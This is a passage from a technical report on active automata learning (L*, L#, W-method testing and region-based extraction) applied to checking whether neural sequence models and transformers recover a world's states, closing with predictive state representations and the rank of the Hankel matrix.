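Answering a membership query about the language a sequence model accepts means running the model on the string and checking whether every token clears the acceptance threshold. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer for a neural network, but the theory starts by assuming a teacher that always answers correctly.

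### The observation table

The learner records the answers in a finite piece of the Hankel matrix, whose rows are labeled by prefixes and columns by suffixes. An entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language, and 0 otherwise. The upper rows are for the prefixes that the learner uses to represent states, and the lower rows are for every one-symbol extension of those prefixes that is not already in the upper part.

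Prefixes with different rows belong to different Nerode classes, but prefixes with identical rows may also belong to different classes if the table does not yet include a suffix that separates them. The number of distinct rows therefore never exceeds the number of classes, and it approaches that number as the learner adds suffixes.

Before building a hypothesis, the learner makes sure that the table has two properties:

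- It is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. If a row is missing, the learner moves its prefix to the upper part.
- It is consistent if, whenever two upper prefixes have the same row, adding the same symbol to both again gives two prefixes with the same row. If adding a gives rows that differ in the column for suffix e, the learner adds ae as a new column, which separates the original prefixes.

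The hypothesis has one state for each different row in the upper part. It starts in the row of the empty string, and symbol a takes it from the row of s to the row of sa. A state accepts if its entry for the empty suffix is 1. This is the construction from the proof of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, with rows in place of classes. Closedness ensures that every transition leads to one of these states, and consistency ensures that the target does not depend on which prefix represents the row.

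The strings in the upper part must also include all their prefixes, and the column strings must include all their suffixes. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, give an example where a suffix is missing. The language is the set of strings of at least two a's, the only upper prefix is the empty string, and the suffixes are the empty string and aa. The empty string and a have the same row, (0, 1), so the table is closed and consistent. But the hypothesis has a single rejecting state, although the table records that aa is in the language. Adding the missing suffix a separates the two rows.

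### A run on the corridor

At first the upper part contains only the empty string, which is legal. The row for L is 0, which does not appear in the upper part, so the learner moves L up and asks about LL and LR. This gives a closed and consistent table:

| Part | Prefix | Empty suffix |
|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | 1 |
| upper | L | 0 |
| lower | R | 1 |
| lower | LL | 0 |
| lower | LR | 0 |

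The hypothesis has one accepting state and one rejecting state. R keeps it in the accepting state and L moves it permanently to the rejecting state, so it accepts only strings of R. Suppose the teacher answers the first equivalence query with the counterexample RRRR, which the hypothesis accepts although the fourth step hits the wall.

The learner adds R, RR, RRR and RRRR to the upper part and fills in the new entries. The table is now inconsistent, and the learner has to add three suffixes:

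| Suffix added | Prefixes with the same row | How their extensions differ | Different rows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | (empty) and R | L is illegal, RL is legal | 3 |
| LL | R and RR | RLL is illegal, RRLL is legal | 4 |
| R | RR and RRR | RRR is legal, RRRR is illegal | 5 |

The final table is as follows. The last column is for the reader and is not available to the learner:

| Part | Prefix | (empty) | L | LL | R | True state |
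|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | cell 1 |
| upper | L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| upper | R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | cell 2 |
| upper | RR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | cell 3 |
| upper | RRR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | cell 4 |
| upper | RRRR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | LL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | LR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | RL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | cell 1 |
| lower | RRL | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | cell 2 |
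| lower | RRRL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | cell 3 |
| lower | RRRRL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | RRRRR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |

The five different rows match the five states of the corridor, and the transitions are also correct. For example, L leads from the row of RR to the row of RRL, which is the same as the row of R, so L takes the walker from cell 3 to cell 2. The teacher confirms this hypothesis at the second equivalence query. The suffix LLL would also have separated RR from RRR, as R did, so another implementation might produce different columns but the same automaton.

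The table has 52 entries but takes only 34 membership queries to fill, because the same string can fill several entries. Of those 34 strings, 17 extend a string already found to be illegal. A learner with a built-in rule that illegal strings stay illegal could fill in those entries without queries. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) presents learning algorithms for machines with persistent errors of this kind.

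### Why L* stops

The proof that L* finds a language's minimal DFA uses two facts about a closed and consistent table. The hypothesis agrees with every entry in the table, and any DFA that also agrees with every entry but accepts a different language has more states.

The second fact follows from the counting argument used to show that minimal DFAs are unique. A DFA that agrees with the table needs a separate state for each distinct row, and if it has no other states, it differs from the hypothesis only in the names of its states.

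When the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it to the table's prefixes and keeps every existing entry. The next hypothesis therefore still agrees with the old table and also classifies the counterexample correctly, so it accepts a different language from the old hypothesis and must have more states. The first hypothesis has at least one state and no hypothesis has more than n, so the learner receives at most n − 1 counterexamples and makes at most n equivalence queries.

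Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and produced what they believe is the first machine-checked proof of its correctness. Their version separates the assumption that the teacher's counterexamples are genuine from the assumption that it confirms only correct hypotheses. The first is enough to guarantee that L* stops and that its result has at most n states. The second is needed only to guarantee that the result is correct. A wrongly confirmed hypothesis always has fewer than n states, so a learner that knows n can tell when it has finished. In the corridor example, a learner that knew the minimal DFA had five states could skip the second equivalence query.

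The number of membership queries is also limited. Let k be the number of symbols and m the length of the longest counterexample. The upper part starts with one prefix, gains at most n − 1 through closing the table, and gains at most m from each counterexample. Including the lower part multiplies the number of rows by at most k + 1. There are at most n columns, because each new suffix increases the number of different rows. The table therefore has at most

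(k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n

entries, which grows in proportion to kmn². For the corridor this gives 315, far more than the 34 queries the run needed.

When L* learns from a model, n is the number of states in the model's own automaton, which can be larger than the world's. Suppose a corridor model's only mistake is that, after one particular history of ten moves ending in cell 1, it allows a step to the left and then nothing more. Its minimal DFA has to track whether the walker is still following that history, so it has 17 states instead of 5. If a model's errors depend on the history in a way no finite automaton can describe, every hypothesis is wrong, so L* never stops.

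### Learning from examples alone

L* can query any string, but a passive learner has to work with the examples it receives. If the data include RRLL but not RLL, they may not show whether R and RR lead to the same state. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess can force errors elsewhere in the automaton.

Mark Gold showed in *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data* (1978) that finding the smallest DFA that fits a set of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every set of data unless P = NP. In 1993, Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth extended this result to finding a DFA whose size is within any fixed polynomial of the smallest. The problem is easy if the data include every string up to a sufficient length, but hard if even a small fraction of those strings are missing.

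The difficulty remains even if the learner, such as a neural network, only has to predict well and need not write down a small automaton. In 1994, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that an efficient method that could classify strings even slightly better than chance, for every DFA and every distribution of examples, could be used to break the RSA encryption system.

The proof in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* shows why listing the legal next moves doesn't help a learner. It starts with a hard-to-learn automaton A that reads strings of N zeros and ones. It then builds a new world in which strings have N + 1 symbols and are valid if they end in 1 or if A accepts their first N symbols. Until N symbols have been read, both moves are always legal, so the list of legal moves gives no information about A. After N symbols, 0 is legal exactly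 when A accepts the string so far. Predicting the legal moves at that point is therefore as hard as learning A.

Because these results concern the worst case, a network may still learn a particular world, as the synthetic Othello model nearly did. But they do explain why a general guarantee like that of L* needs queries.

L* also needs both kinds of query. On a keypad, for example, digits might always be legal until the door opens, while "open" is legal only when the digits entered so far are exactly the four-digit code. Eight states are enough to describe this keypad, but a learner with only membership queries may have to try all 10,000 codes. A single equivalence query can reveal the code, because if the learner proposes that "open" is never legal, any counterexample must begin with the code followed by "open".

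The counterexample is essential because a bare "no" to each proposed code would rule out only that code. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) proves that no learner can succeed in a polynomial number of queries if equivalence queries return only yes or no. In general, counterexamples without membership queries are not enough either. But Ibarra and Jiang's *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* shows that they are enough if the teacher always returns the first one in lexicographical order, which gives the learner extra information.

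### Getting more from a counterexample

L* adds every prefix of a counterexample to its table, which is wasteful when the counterexample is long. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found that adding one well-chosen suffix is enough to reveal a new state. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (2014) explains that a binary search can find this suffix with about log₂ m membership queries, where m is the length of the counterexample.

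The method keeps one representative prefix for each state of the hypothesis. It replaces a growing part of the counterexample with the representative of the state that the hypothesis reaches there. In the first corridor hypothesis, the empty string represents the accepting state, so RRRR gives the following strings:

| Moves replaced | Resulting string | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | RRRR | no |
| 1 | RRR | yes |
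| 2 | RR | yes |
| 3 | R | yes |
| 4 | (empty) | yes |

The first answer is the correct one for the counterexample, and the last is the hypothesis's output for it. These always differ, so the answer must change somewhere in between. Here it changes when the empty string replaces the first R, so the suffix RRR distinguishes R from the empty string, which the hypothesis had merged. The search checks the middle of the list, then the middle of the half where the answer changes, and so on. For a counterexample of 1,000 moves, it needs about ten queries, while L* might add 1,000 prefixes.

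Adding RRR as a column gives R its own row. The new hypothesis still accepts RRRR, so the learner can search the same counterexample twice more, which yields the suffixes RR and then R. The table then has five different rows, and the second equivalence query succeeds after 29 membership queries instead of 34. With one prefix per state, the upper part has at most n rows, and the number of membership queries grows as kn² + n log m.

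After the first search, the hypothesis also contradicted its own table, which recorded RRRR as illegal. This happened because the columns included RRR but not its suffixes RR and R. *LearnLib 10 Years Later* (2025), which describes a widely used software library for automata learning, presents two newer algorithms, Lλ and TTTλ. They avoid redundant prefixes and suffixes, but for each suffix they use, they also keep all of its suffixes.

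The table method also queries every suffix for every prefix, even when a few answers would identify the state. Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's version, from a 1994 textbook, arranges the suffixes in a discrimination tree, where each answer determines the next query. For the corridor, the first query could check whether the prefix is legal. If it is, the second checks whether LL can follow. If LL can't follow, L distinguishes cell 1 from cell 2; if it can, R distinguishes cell 3 from cell 4. Three queries identify any cell and one identifies the reject state, whereas the final table used four for every prefix.

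The learner needs about ten queries to identify one of 1,000 states with a balanced tree, but it can need almost 1,000 with a badly unbalanced one, so the worst case is no better than with a table. Long counterexamples can also leave long suffixes in the tree, which the learner has to repeat in many later queries. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) removes this redundancy by replacing long suffixes with shorter ones as the learner discovers more states.

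### Proving that states differ

L* and its descendants assume that two prefixes lead to the same state until they find a suffix that separates them. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#, an algorithm that focuses instead on establishing differences. It keeps a tree of everything it has observed and looks for prefixes that are apart, meaning that some suffix already in the tree gave different results after each. This proves that the prefixes lead to different states, so later observations cannot overturn it.

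L# works with machines that give an output after every move, which in the corridor would be "legal" or "illegal". The walk RRRR gives "legal" three times and then "illegal". This single walk shows that the empty string, R, RR and RRR are pairwise apart, because three steps to the right are legal from the start, two after R, one after RR and none after RRR. L* had to add three columns to separate the same four prefixes.

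The algorithm maintains a basis of prefixes that are all apart from one another, and a frontier of prefixes one move beyond them. It applies four rules:

1. If a frontier prefix is apart from every prefix in the basis, it represents a new state, so move it to the basis.
2. If a basis prefix has a move with no recorded output, ask about that move.
3. If a frontier prefix could still match two basis prefixes, take a suffix that separates those two and try it after the frontier prefix. The result must rule out at least one of them.
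4. If no frontier prefix is apart from the whole basis and every basis prefix has all its moves, build a hypothesis, check it against the tree, and make an equivalence query. Use a binary search to analyse any counterexample.

For example, RRL could match either R or RR. The suffix RR is legal after R and RRL but not after RR, so RRL cannot match RR. Each rule adds to the basis, fills in a missing move or proves a new difference. The size of the true machine limits how often each of these can happen, so the algorithm must stop.

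L# has the same worst-case bound as the best earlier methods. On models of bank cards and network protocols with up to 66 states, Vaandrager and colleagues found that it needed between kn and 4kn queries, or one to four for each frontier prefix. Its total work was similar to that of the other methods because most of it went into testing the hypotheses.

*An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) extends L# to languages that are only partly specified. The teacher can leave some strings undecided, and the learner finds a smallest DFA that classifies the rest correctly. This could suit sequence models, since a tester could leave undecided any string with a token close to the acceptance threshold. But the bound on the number of queries becomes exponential in the size of the automaton.

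### The size of the worlds

A polynomial number of queries can still be far too many. The taxi world has about 21 million states and nine symbols that matter during a ride (eight compass directions and the end token). Even one query for each state and symbol would take about 190 million queries, and kn² is about 4 × 10¹⁵. Vaandrager and colleagues could not learn a machine with 3,410 states and 78 inputs because its observation tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

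A researcher could make the taxi problem much smaller by fixing the origin and destination and learning only the directions that follow. The true automaton for one destination has about 4,580 states, so kn is about 41,000. Learning the model's automaton would be feasible if it were about the same size, but the model's errors could make it much larger. The result would also cover only one destination, and Beckmann and colleagues found that the error rate depends heavily on how far away the destination is.

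Othello and chess are harder to reduce in this way. Their rules are short, but the guarantee for L* depends on the number of states, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the rules. Learning the short description directly can also be hard. Regular expressions can be exponentially shorter than equivalent DFAs, but Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* that they are hard to learn even with membership queries.

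Vaandrager and colleagues cite a study that applied automata learning to 202 industrial software components from ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Learning succeeded on 134 of them within a time limit. The main bottleneck was checking whether each hypothesis was correct.

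## Checking a learned automaton against a neural network

When L* produces a candidate automaton for a neural network, testing cannot confirm that the two are equivalent, because the equivalence query covers infinitely many strings. Testers instead search for a counterexample and accept the automaton if they find none. How strongly this result supports equivalence depends on how they searched.

### Drawing random strings

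The simplest search runs the network and the automaton on random strings and compares their verdicts. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, worked out how many strings to draw. Let α be the share of strings on which the learner can tolerate a wrong automaton, and β the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse one. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the learner draws

qᵢ = (1/α)(ln(1/β) + i ln 2)

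strings, rounded up. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first query takes 369 strings, the second 439 and the tenth 993.

If the automaton is wrong on at least a share α of strings, q random draws miss every error with probability at most (1 − α)^q. The formula makes q large enough to keep this probability below β/2ⁱ on the i-th query, so the risks over all queries (β/2, β/4, β/8 and so on) add up to no more than β. The number of draws has to grow because every query gives the learner another chance to accept a bad automaton.

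The guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the test strings were drawn. In the corridor example, the learner's first hypothesis accepted only strings of Rs. If a tester checks it on strings of 30 moves, each chosen by a coin toss, only 0.125% of the strings are legal walks. The hypothesis is therefore wrong on far less than 1% of strings and has a 63% chance of passing 369 draws. If it passes, the learner stops with two states instead of five, without violating the guarantee. If the tester drew only legal walks, an automaton that accepts everything would always pass.

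Angluin gives an example in which the guarantee permits an answer that is almost always wrong. The unknown language contains a single string of n zeros and ones. A learner restricted to equivalence queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them to find it. With random draws, the number needed to meet the guarantee grows only in proportion to n. But if the string never appears in the draws, the learner can output any string it has not yet seen, because its guess and the correct string are both probably rare.

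A learner that uses samples may also never stop if the target language isn't regular. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) points this out and therefore sets a maximum number of rounds.

### A combination lock

Choosing the test strings more carefully cannot fully solve the problem, because Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no limit on its number of states. If the longest test has 50 moves, another machine could pass every test by copying the first one for 50 moves, counting them as it goes, and then rejecting everything. A neural network's behavior can also change beyond a certain length, as it did in the chess models that became unreliable after move 150.

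If the hypothesis has r states and the network behaves like an automaton with at most s states, a complete test is possible. By the earlier bound for comparing two automata, a tester only needs to compare them on every string of up to r + s − 2 symbols, but there may be far too many strings to try.

In a world where eight moves are always legal, a model might allow all eight except after one particular sequence of 20 opening moves, when it rejects everything. There are 8²⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible sequences, and testing a wrong one gives no clue to the right one. At a million sequences per second, trying them all would take about 36,500 years. A search guided by the model's probabilities, like the one used on chess models, would help only if those probabilities began to change before the error.

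The faulty model is nevertheless small. Its automaton needs 23 states: 21 to record how much of the code the user has entered, one shared by all histories that have departed from the code, and one for rejection. The correct automaton has one state, so 22 extra states are enough to hide the error.

### Allowing for a few extra states

The W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow developed in the 1970s, gives a complete test for machines with a limited number of extra states. Suppose the hypothesis has n states and the tester is willing to assume that the network has at most e more. Each test string joins three parts:

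1. a prefix that leads to a state of the hypothesis, with one such prefix for each state
2. any sequence of up to e + 1 moves
3. a suffix from a set W, which contains the empty suffix and enough others to separate every pair of states in the hypothesis.

If the network passes every test and the assumption about its size is correct, it accepts the same language as the hypothesis. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) notes that the basic version, with no extra states, needs only a polynomial number of tests to establish agreement on infinitely many inputs.

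The proof builds a bisimulation. The n prefixes lead the network to n different states, because its answers to the suffixes in W differ after each prefix. Any other state is at most e moves away from one of these, so the tests visit every state of the network. The answers to W match each of these states with exactly one state of the hypothesis. The tests also make one more move from each state and apply W again, which confirms that matching states lead to matching states.

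For the corridor, the prefixes can be the empty string, L, R, RR and RRR, and W can contain the empty suffix, L, LL and R. With e = 0 the method tries 29 different strings. The final L* table already contains the answers to all of them, so this version of the test gives no new information. This fits the earlier result that any other automaton consistent with a closed and consistent table has more states than the hypothesis.

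With one extra state, the W-method tries 59 strings, and each further state roughly doubles that number. The corridor model described earlier makes a single mistake after one particular history of ten moves, which gives it 17 states instead of five. The W-method is certain to catch this mistake if the tester sets e, the number of extra states, to 12. This requires trying 122,879 strings.

With more symbols, the cost rises faster. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as growing in proportion to

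n²k^(e+1),

where k is the number of symbols, and notes that the exponential factor is unavoidable. The combination lock shows why. A lock with a code of c moves adds c + 2 states, and a test that catches every such lock has to try every code.

For taxi rides with a fixed origin and destination, n is about 4,580 and k is nine. With no extra states, n²k is about 190 million, and allowing for ten raises the figure to about 7 × 10¹⁷. Some later methods use fewer suffixes. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes the Wp-method, which gives each state its own smaller set of suffixes, but the number of tests still grows exponentially with e.

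*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) notes that testers often assume a maximum number of extra states. An engineer who knows how a piece of software works may have grounds for such an assumption, but there is usually no basis for choosing the number for a trained network. Without a justified maximum, a tester who finds no counterexample knows only that the automaton matches the network on the strings tried. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) describes the result of learning with this kind of check in the same way.

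### Looking inside a recurrent network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the network's activations to guide the search, unlike the two methods above. Its networks are recurrent and classify each string as inside or outside a language.

For an equivalence query, they divide the possible values of the vector that the network carries forward into regions, and treat each region as a state. The search goes as follows:

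1. Begin with a single region that contains every vector.
2. Explore strings in order of length, recording the region and the hypothesis state that each one leads to.
3. If the network and the hypothesis classify a string differently, return it as a counterexample.
4. If two strings lead to the same region but to different hypothesis states, find a suffix that separates those states. Run the network on both strings with the suffix added.
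5. If the hypothesis is wrong about either extended string, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the network really does separate the two histories, so split the region between them and restart the exploration.
6. Accept the hypothesis if the exploration finishes without a conflict.

Every counterexample is genuine because it comes from running the network. A decision to accept the hypothesis is less reliable, because the method explores onward from only one vector in each region, and other vectors in the same region may behave differently. Weiss and colleagues say that agreement between the regions and the hypothesis does not guarantee that the hypothesis matches the network. Mascherbauer and Aichernig's proof implies that, with a teacher of this kind, the extracted automaton can have too few states but never more than the network's own minimal automaton.

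The method works well on networks that have learned simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages whose automata have at most five states, and extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random languages and gave each extraction 30 seconds. For 36 of these networks, the method accepted an automaton for exactly the language the network was trained on. For one other, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

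They compared the region method with random sampling on strings of letters and balanced parentheses. No finite automaton recognizes this language at every depth of nesting, so each counterexample extended L*'s automaton by one level. After 400 seconds, the region method had reached a depth of eight for both networks they tested, while random sampling had reached two for one network and three for the other. The region method also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings.

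The search found errors even more quickly in a network trained to recognize simple email addresses. The network had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. The search found each of these in less than four seconds. A random sampler found no counterexample in 400 seconds, apart from one the researchers supplied at the start.

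The way Weiss and colleagues generated the data may explain why the test set missed these errors. They built valid addresses of at least nine characters and made invalid ones by altering valid ones. The training and test sets came from the same source, so a six-character string such as "25.net" would be rare in both. They report finding simple errors in many other networks with perfect test scores but don't say what share of such networks had them.

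Extraction gave a much worse description of the email network. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The search for the next one ran out of time. The three misclassified addresses prove that the network has not learned the language, but the 134-state automaton is little help in working out what the network learned instead.

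### From recurrent networks to transformers

A transformer has no such running vector, so *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) works through a recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer.

 

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) object that the resulting automaton describes the imitation instead of the transformer. They apply the region method directly to the transformer's activations just before the output step.

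Their transformers have one layer and 16 activations per position, compared with 48 layers and 1,600 activations in the taxi model. Each network trained on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols to predict the state of a small automaton after every symbol. The table gives some of the results, averaged over three networks per row. Both accuracies refer to the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings:

| Language | Training strings | Network's accuracy | Automaton's agreement with network | Correct automaton extracted |
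|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of two cells | all kinds | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Line of three cells | all kinds | 0.950 | 0.950 | 3 of 3 |
| Odd number of 1s | all kinds | 0.458 | 0.496 | 2 of 3 |
| Only 1s | all kinds | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Only 1s | valid only | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 |
| First symbol is 1 | valid only | 0.417 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 |

The lines of cells are the kind Liu and colleagues study, where a walker who steps into a wall stays put. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method extracts the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language.

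However, the method can also extract the correct automaton when the transformer has not learned the language. The networks trained to recognize strings with an odd number of 1s made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and were no better than chance near the end of long strings. In two of three runs, the method still extracted the correct automaton, presumably because it compared only short strings, on which the network was right.

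Extraction is most useful for the networks trained only on valid strings. Their training data never led to the reject state, so they had no examples of what to predict there. The extracted automata lack this state and agree perfectly with the networks, which explains the networks' low accuracy on test sets that include invalid strings.

Adriaensen and Maene argue that a common score can hide the fact that a network has learned the wrong language. The score counts a string as accepted if the network allows each of its symbols in turn. A network that tracks a walker along a line of cells and labels the legal moves correctly could get a perfect score, even if it allows more moves after the walker hits a wall. Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery doesn't count this as an error, because the model has already rejected the string at the illegal move. A tester who wants to know what a model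 does after an illegal move has to test that separately.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also builds automata from the behavior of language models, but with weaker evidence, since it uses recorded agent runs without queries or examples of invalid runs. Its compact machines are based on which steps directly follow others, and it uses them to predict an agent's next step and to stop runs that are likely to fail. Such a machine can be useful without recovering the state. In the corridor, L and R can each follow either move, so a machine based only on adjacent moves would accept every string that begins with R.

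### How much a small transformer can hide

The automata in these experiments are small, but the smallest automaton equivalent to a transformer can be far larger than the transformer itself. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that when a transformer's size grows polynomially with a number N, the size of this automaton can grow doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2^N. The proof uses a simplified transformer in which each attention step selects a single position, and the result also holds for fixed-precision arithmetic, which uses a fixed number of bits per number.

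An example from Bergsträßer and colleagues shows how a short set of rules can require a long string. A valid string consists of 16 blocks, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111. Each block also contains a letter and a separator, and only certain letters may appear in neighbouring blocks. The program checks a string by comparing each number with the one before it and each letter with its neighbour. The shortest valid string has 96 symbols. With 20-digit binary numbers, it would have about 23 million symbols, although the rules would be only slightly longer. Bergsträßer and colleagues then use a more elaborate construction to make the shortest accepted string doubly exponential in length.

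If L* learned from such a transformer, every string it tried would probably be invalid, so it would propose a one-state automaton that rejects everything. No practical amount of testing would find the counterexample. Reading the transformer's parameters is not a general shortcut either. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two transformers accept the same language is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. These worst-case results concern transformers built for the purpose, so they do not show that trained networks have errors this hard to find.

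For a narrower class of transformers, there is a limit on how long a tester has to look. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study fixed-precision transformers that do not encode the positions of symbols. They prove that two such transformers that agree on every string up to some length C agree on all strings. They give two formulas for C, and the smaller value applies. One of them is the binomial coefficient

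C₁ = (rL + s choose s),

where L is the number of layers in the deeper network, s is the number of symbols, and r is a constant that depends on the number format. If rL were 1,000, C₁ would be 501,501 for two symbols and about 2.9 × 10²¹ for nine. Even the smaller figure is far too large for a tester to try every string up to that length.

The theorem also excludes the worlds in this report. Each transformer in the class behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. The corridor walker can leave cell 1 and come back, so no transformer in the class can recover the corridor for walks of every length.

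Within that class, random sampling gives more information if the strings are long. A run eventually reaches a state it can never leave, and further symbols then cannot change whether the two transformers have disagreed. With two symbols and C = 20, the result guarantees that a random string of 20 symbols has at least a one-in-a-million chance of having reached such a state, and a string of 40 at least a 56% chance. Henry and colleagues prove that if the strings are long enough and the transformers disagree on at most a share α of them, they disagree on less than 3α at any greater length. This partly solves the problem Moore identified, but only for error rates, and sampling would still miss an error as rare as the combination lock's.

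### Using an extracted automaton

An extracted automaton is better evidence that the network distinguishes two histories than that it treats them as equivalent. L* separates two states only after finding a suffix that distinguishes them, but it merges histories whenever it hasn't found such a suffix. If L* finds more mutually distinguishable prefixes than the true world has states, the network has not recovered the world, even if the extraction never finishes.

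When the rules are known, a tester can compare the extracted automaton with the true one exactly. If they differ, the comparison produces a string that they classify differently, and the tester can run the network on it. Either the network misclassifies the string under the true rules, or the extracted automaton doesn't match the network and the string is a new counterexample for L*.

A tester who only wants to find errors can skip L* and use the true automaton as the hypothesis in any of these searches. Extracting an automaton, however, can reveal a pattern in the errors. For the model that places the corridor's right wall one cell too far along, L* would return an automaton with five cells and a reject state, and the fifth cell would explain all the model's illegal moves. But if no one knew the rules, no one could tell from this automaton that the fifth cell was a mistake.

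## Worlds with chance: predictive states and the rank of the Hankel matrix

An automaton that accepts or rejects strings can describe which moves a world allows, but not how likely each move is. In many worlds, those probabilities depend on the state.

Take a machine with two hidden states, A and B, that starts in A and prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. From A it always prints 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B it either prints 1 and stays in B, or prints 0 and moves to A, again with equal probability.

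The machine never begins with a 0 and never prints two 0s in a row, but it can print any other string. Three states are enough to track which strings are possible: one where only a 1 can follow, one where either symbol can follow, and a reject state. A model that tracked just these states could pass the compression and distinction tests. But the probability of a 0 varies within the second state. It is 1/4 after one 1, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1/2.

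### Counting rows and counting dimensions

The Hankel matrix can hold probabilities as well as verdicts. Its entry for prefix s and suffix x is

H(s, x) = f(sx).

For a language, f is 1 if the joined string is in the language and 0 otherwise. For a random process, f is the probability that the output begins with the joined string.

The number of different rows in a language's matrix is the number of Nerode classes. The rank is the number of rows left after discarding, one at a time, any row that can be obtained from the remaining ones by scaling and adding. Suppose one room has no exits, one has only exit b, one has only exit c, and one has both. In the columns for b and c, their rows are 00, 10, 01 and 11. These are four different rows, but their rank is 2, because 11 is the sum of 10 and 01, and 00 is either of them multiplied by zero. The corridor has five classes but rank 4, because the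 row for its reject state is all zeros, which counts as a class but doesn't add to the rank.

The gap can be much larger when entries hold numbers. In the seating puzzle with three people, suppose each entry counted the arrangements consistent with all the statements. Each row would then be the sum of the rows for the arrangements still possible. The rank would be 6, although the six arrangements form 63 non-empty sets.

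For a random process, two histories lead to the same predictive state if they give every continuation the same probability. Dividing each row by the probability of its prefix turns its entries into these conditional probabilities and leaves the rank unchanged. For the two-state machine, some of the entries are:

| History | Chance of being in B | 0 next | 1 next | 10 next | 11 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
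| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| 111 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

After n 1s in a row, the chance of being in B is n/(n + 1). This value is different for every n, so the machine has infinitely many predictive states. No model that uses only a fixed number of past symbols can predict the machine's output exactly.

Yet the rank is only 2, because every row is a weighted average of two rows, the one for a machine known to be in A and the one for a machine known to be in B. The weights form the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history.

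The same argument covers any hidden Markov model (HMM), a process whose visible symbols depend on a hidden state that changes at random. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) write the matrix of conditional probabilities as a product of two factors. The first lists the belief state after each history, and the second gives the probability of each continuation from each hidden state. With k hidden states, the first factor has k columns, so the matrix's rank is at most k.

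### States made of predictions

In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations (PSRs), which replace beliefs about hidden states with predictions about observable events. A PSR uses a set of continuations, called core tests, whose columns in the Hankel matrix are linearly independent, and every other column is a linear combination of them. The state after a history is the list of the core tests' probabilities given that history.

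For the two-state machine, the core tests can be "0 next" and "1 next". Their probabilities add up to 1, so a single number q, the probability of a 0, determines the state. The probability of "11 next" is then

−¼q + ¾(1 − q),

which gives the last column of the table. After the machine prints a 1, the new value of q is the probability of 10 divided by the probability of 1:

q′ = (1/4) / (1 − q).

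Starting from 0, this gives 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, as in the table. After a 0, q returns to 0. Neither rule mentions A or B. In general, for any observation o and core test x, the update is

p(x | ho) = p(ox | h) / p(o | h),

and both probabilities on the right are fixed linear functions of the state after h.

Herbert Jaeger's observable operator models, from 1997, use the same idea but assign each symbol a matrix, or operator, that updates the state. Part of the two-state machine's unscaled Hankel matrix shows how this works:

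| Prefix | Empty suffix | 1 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
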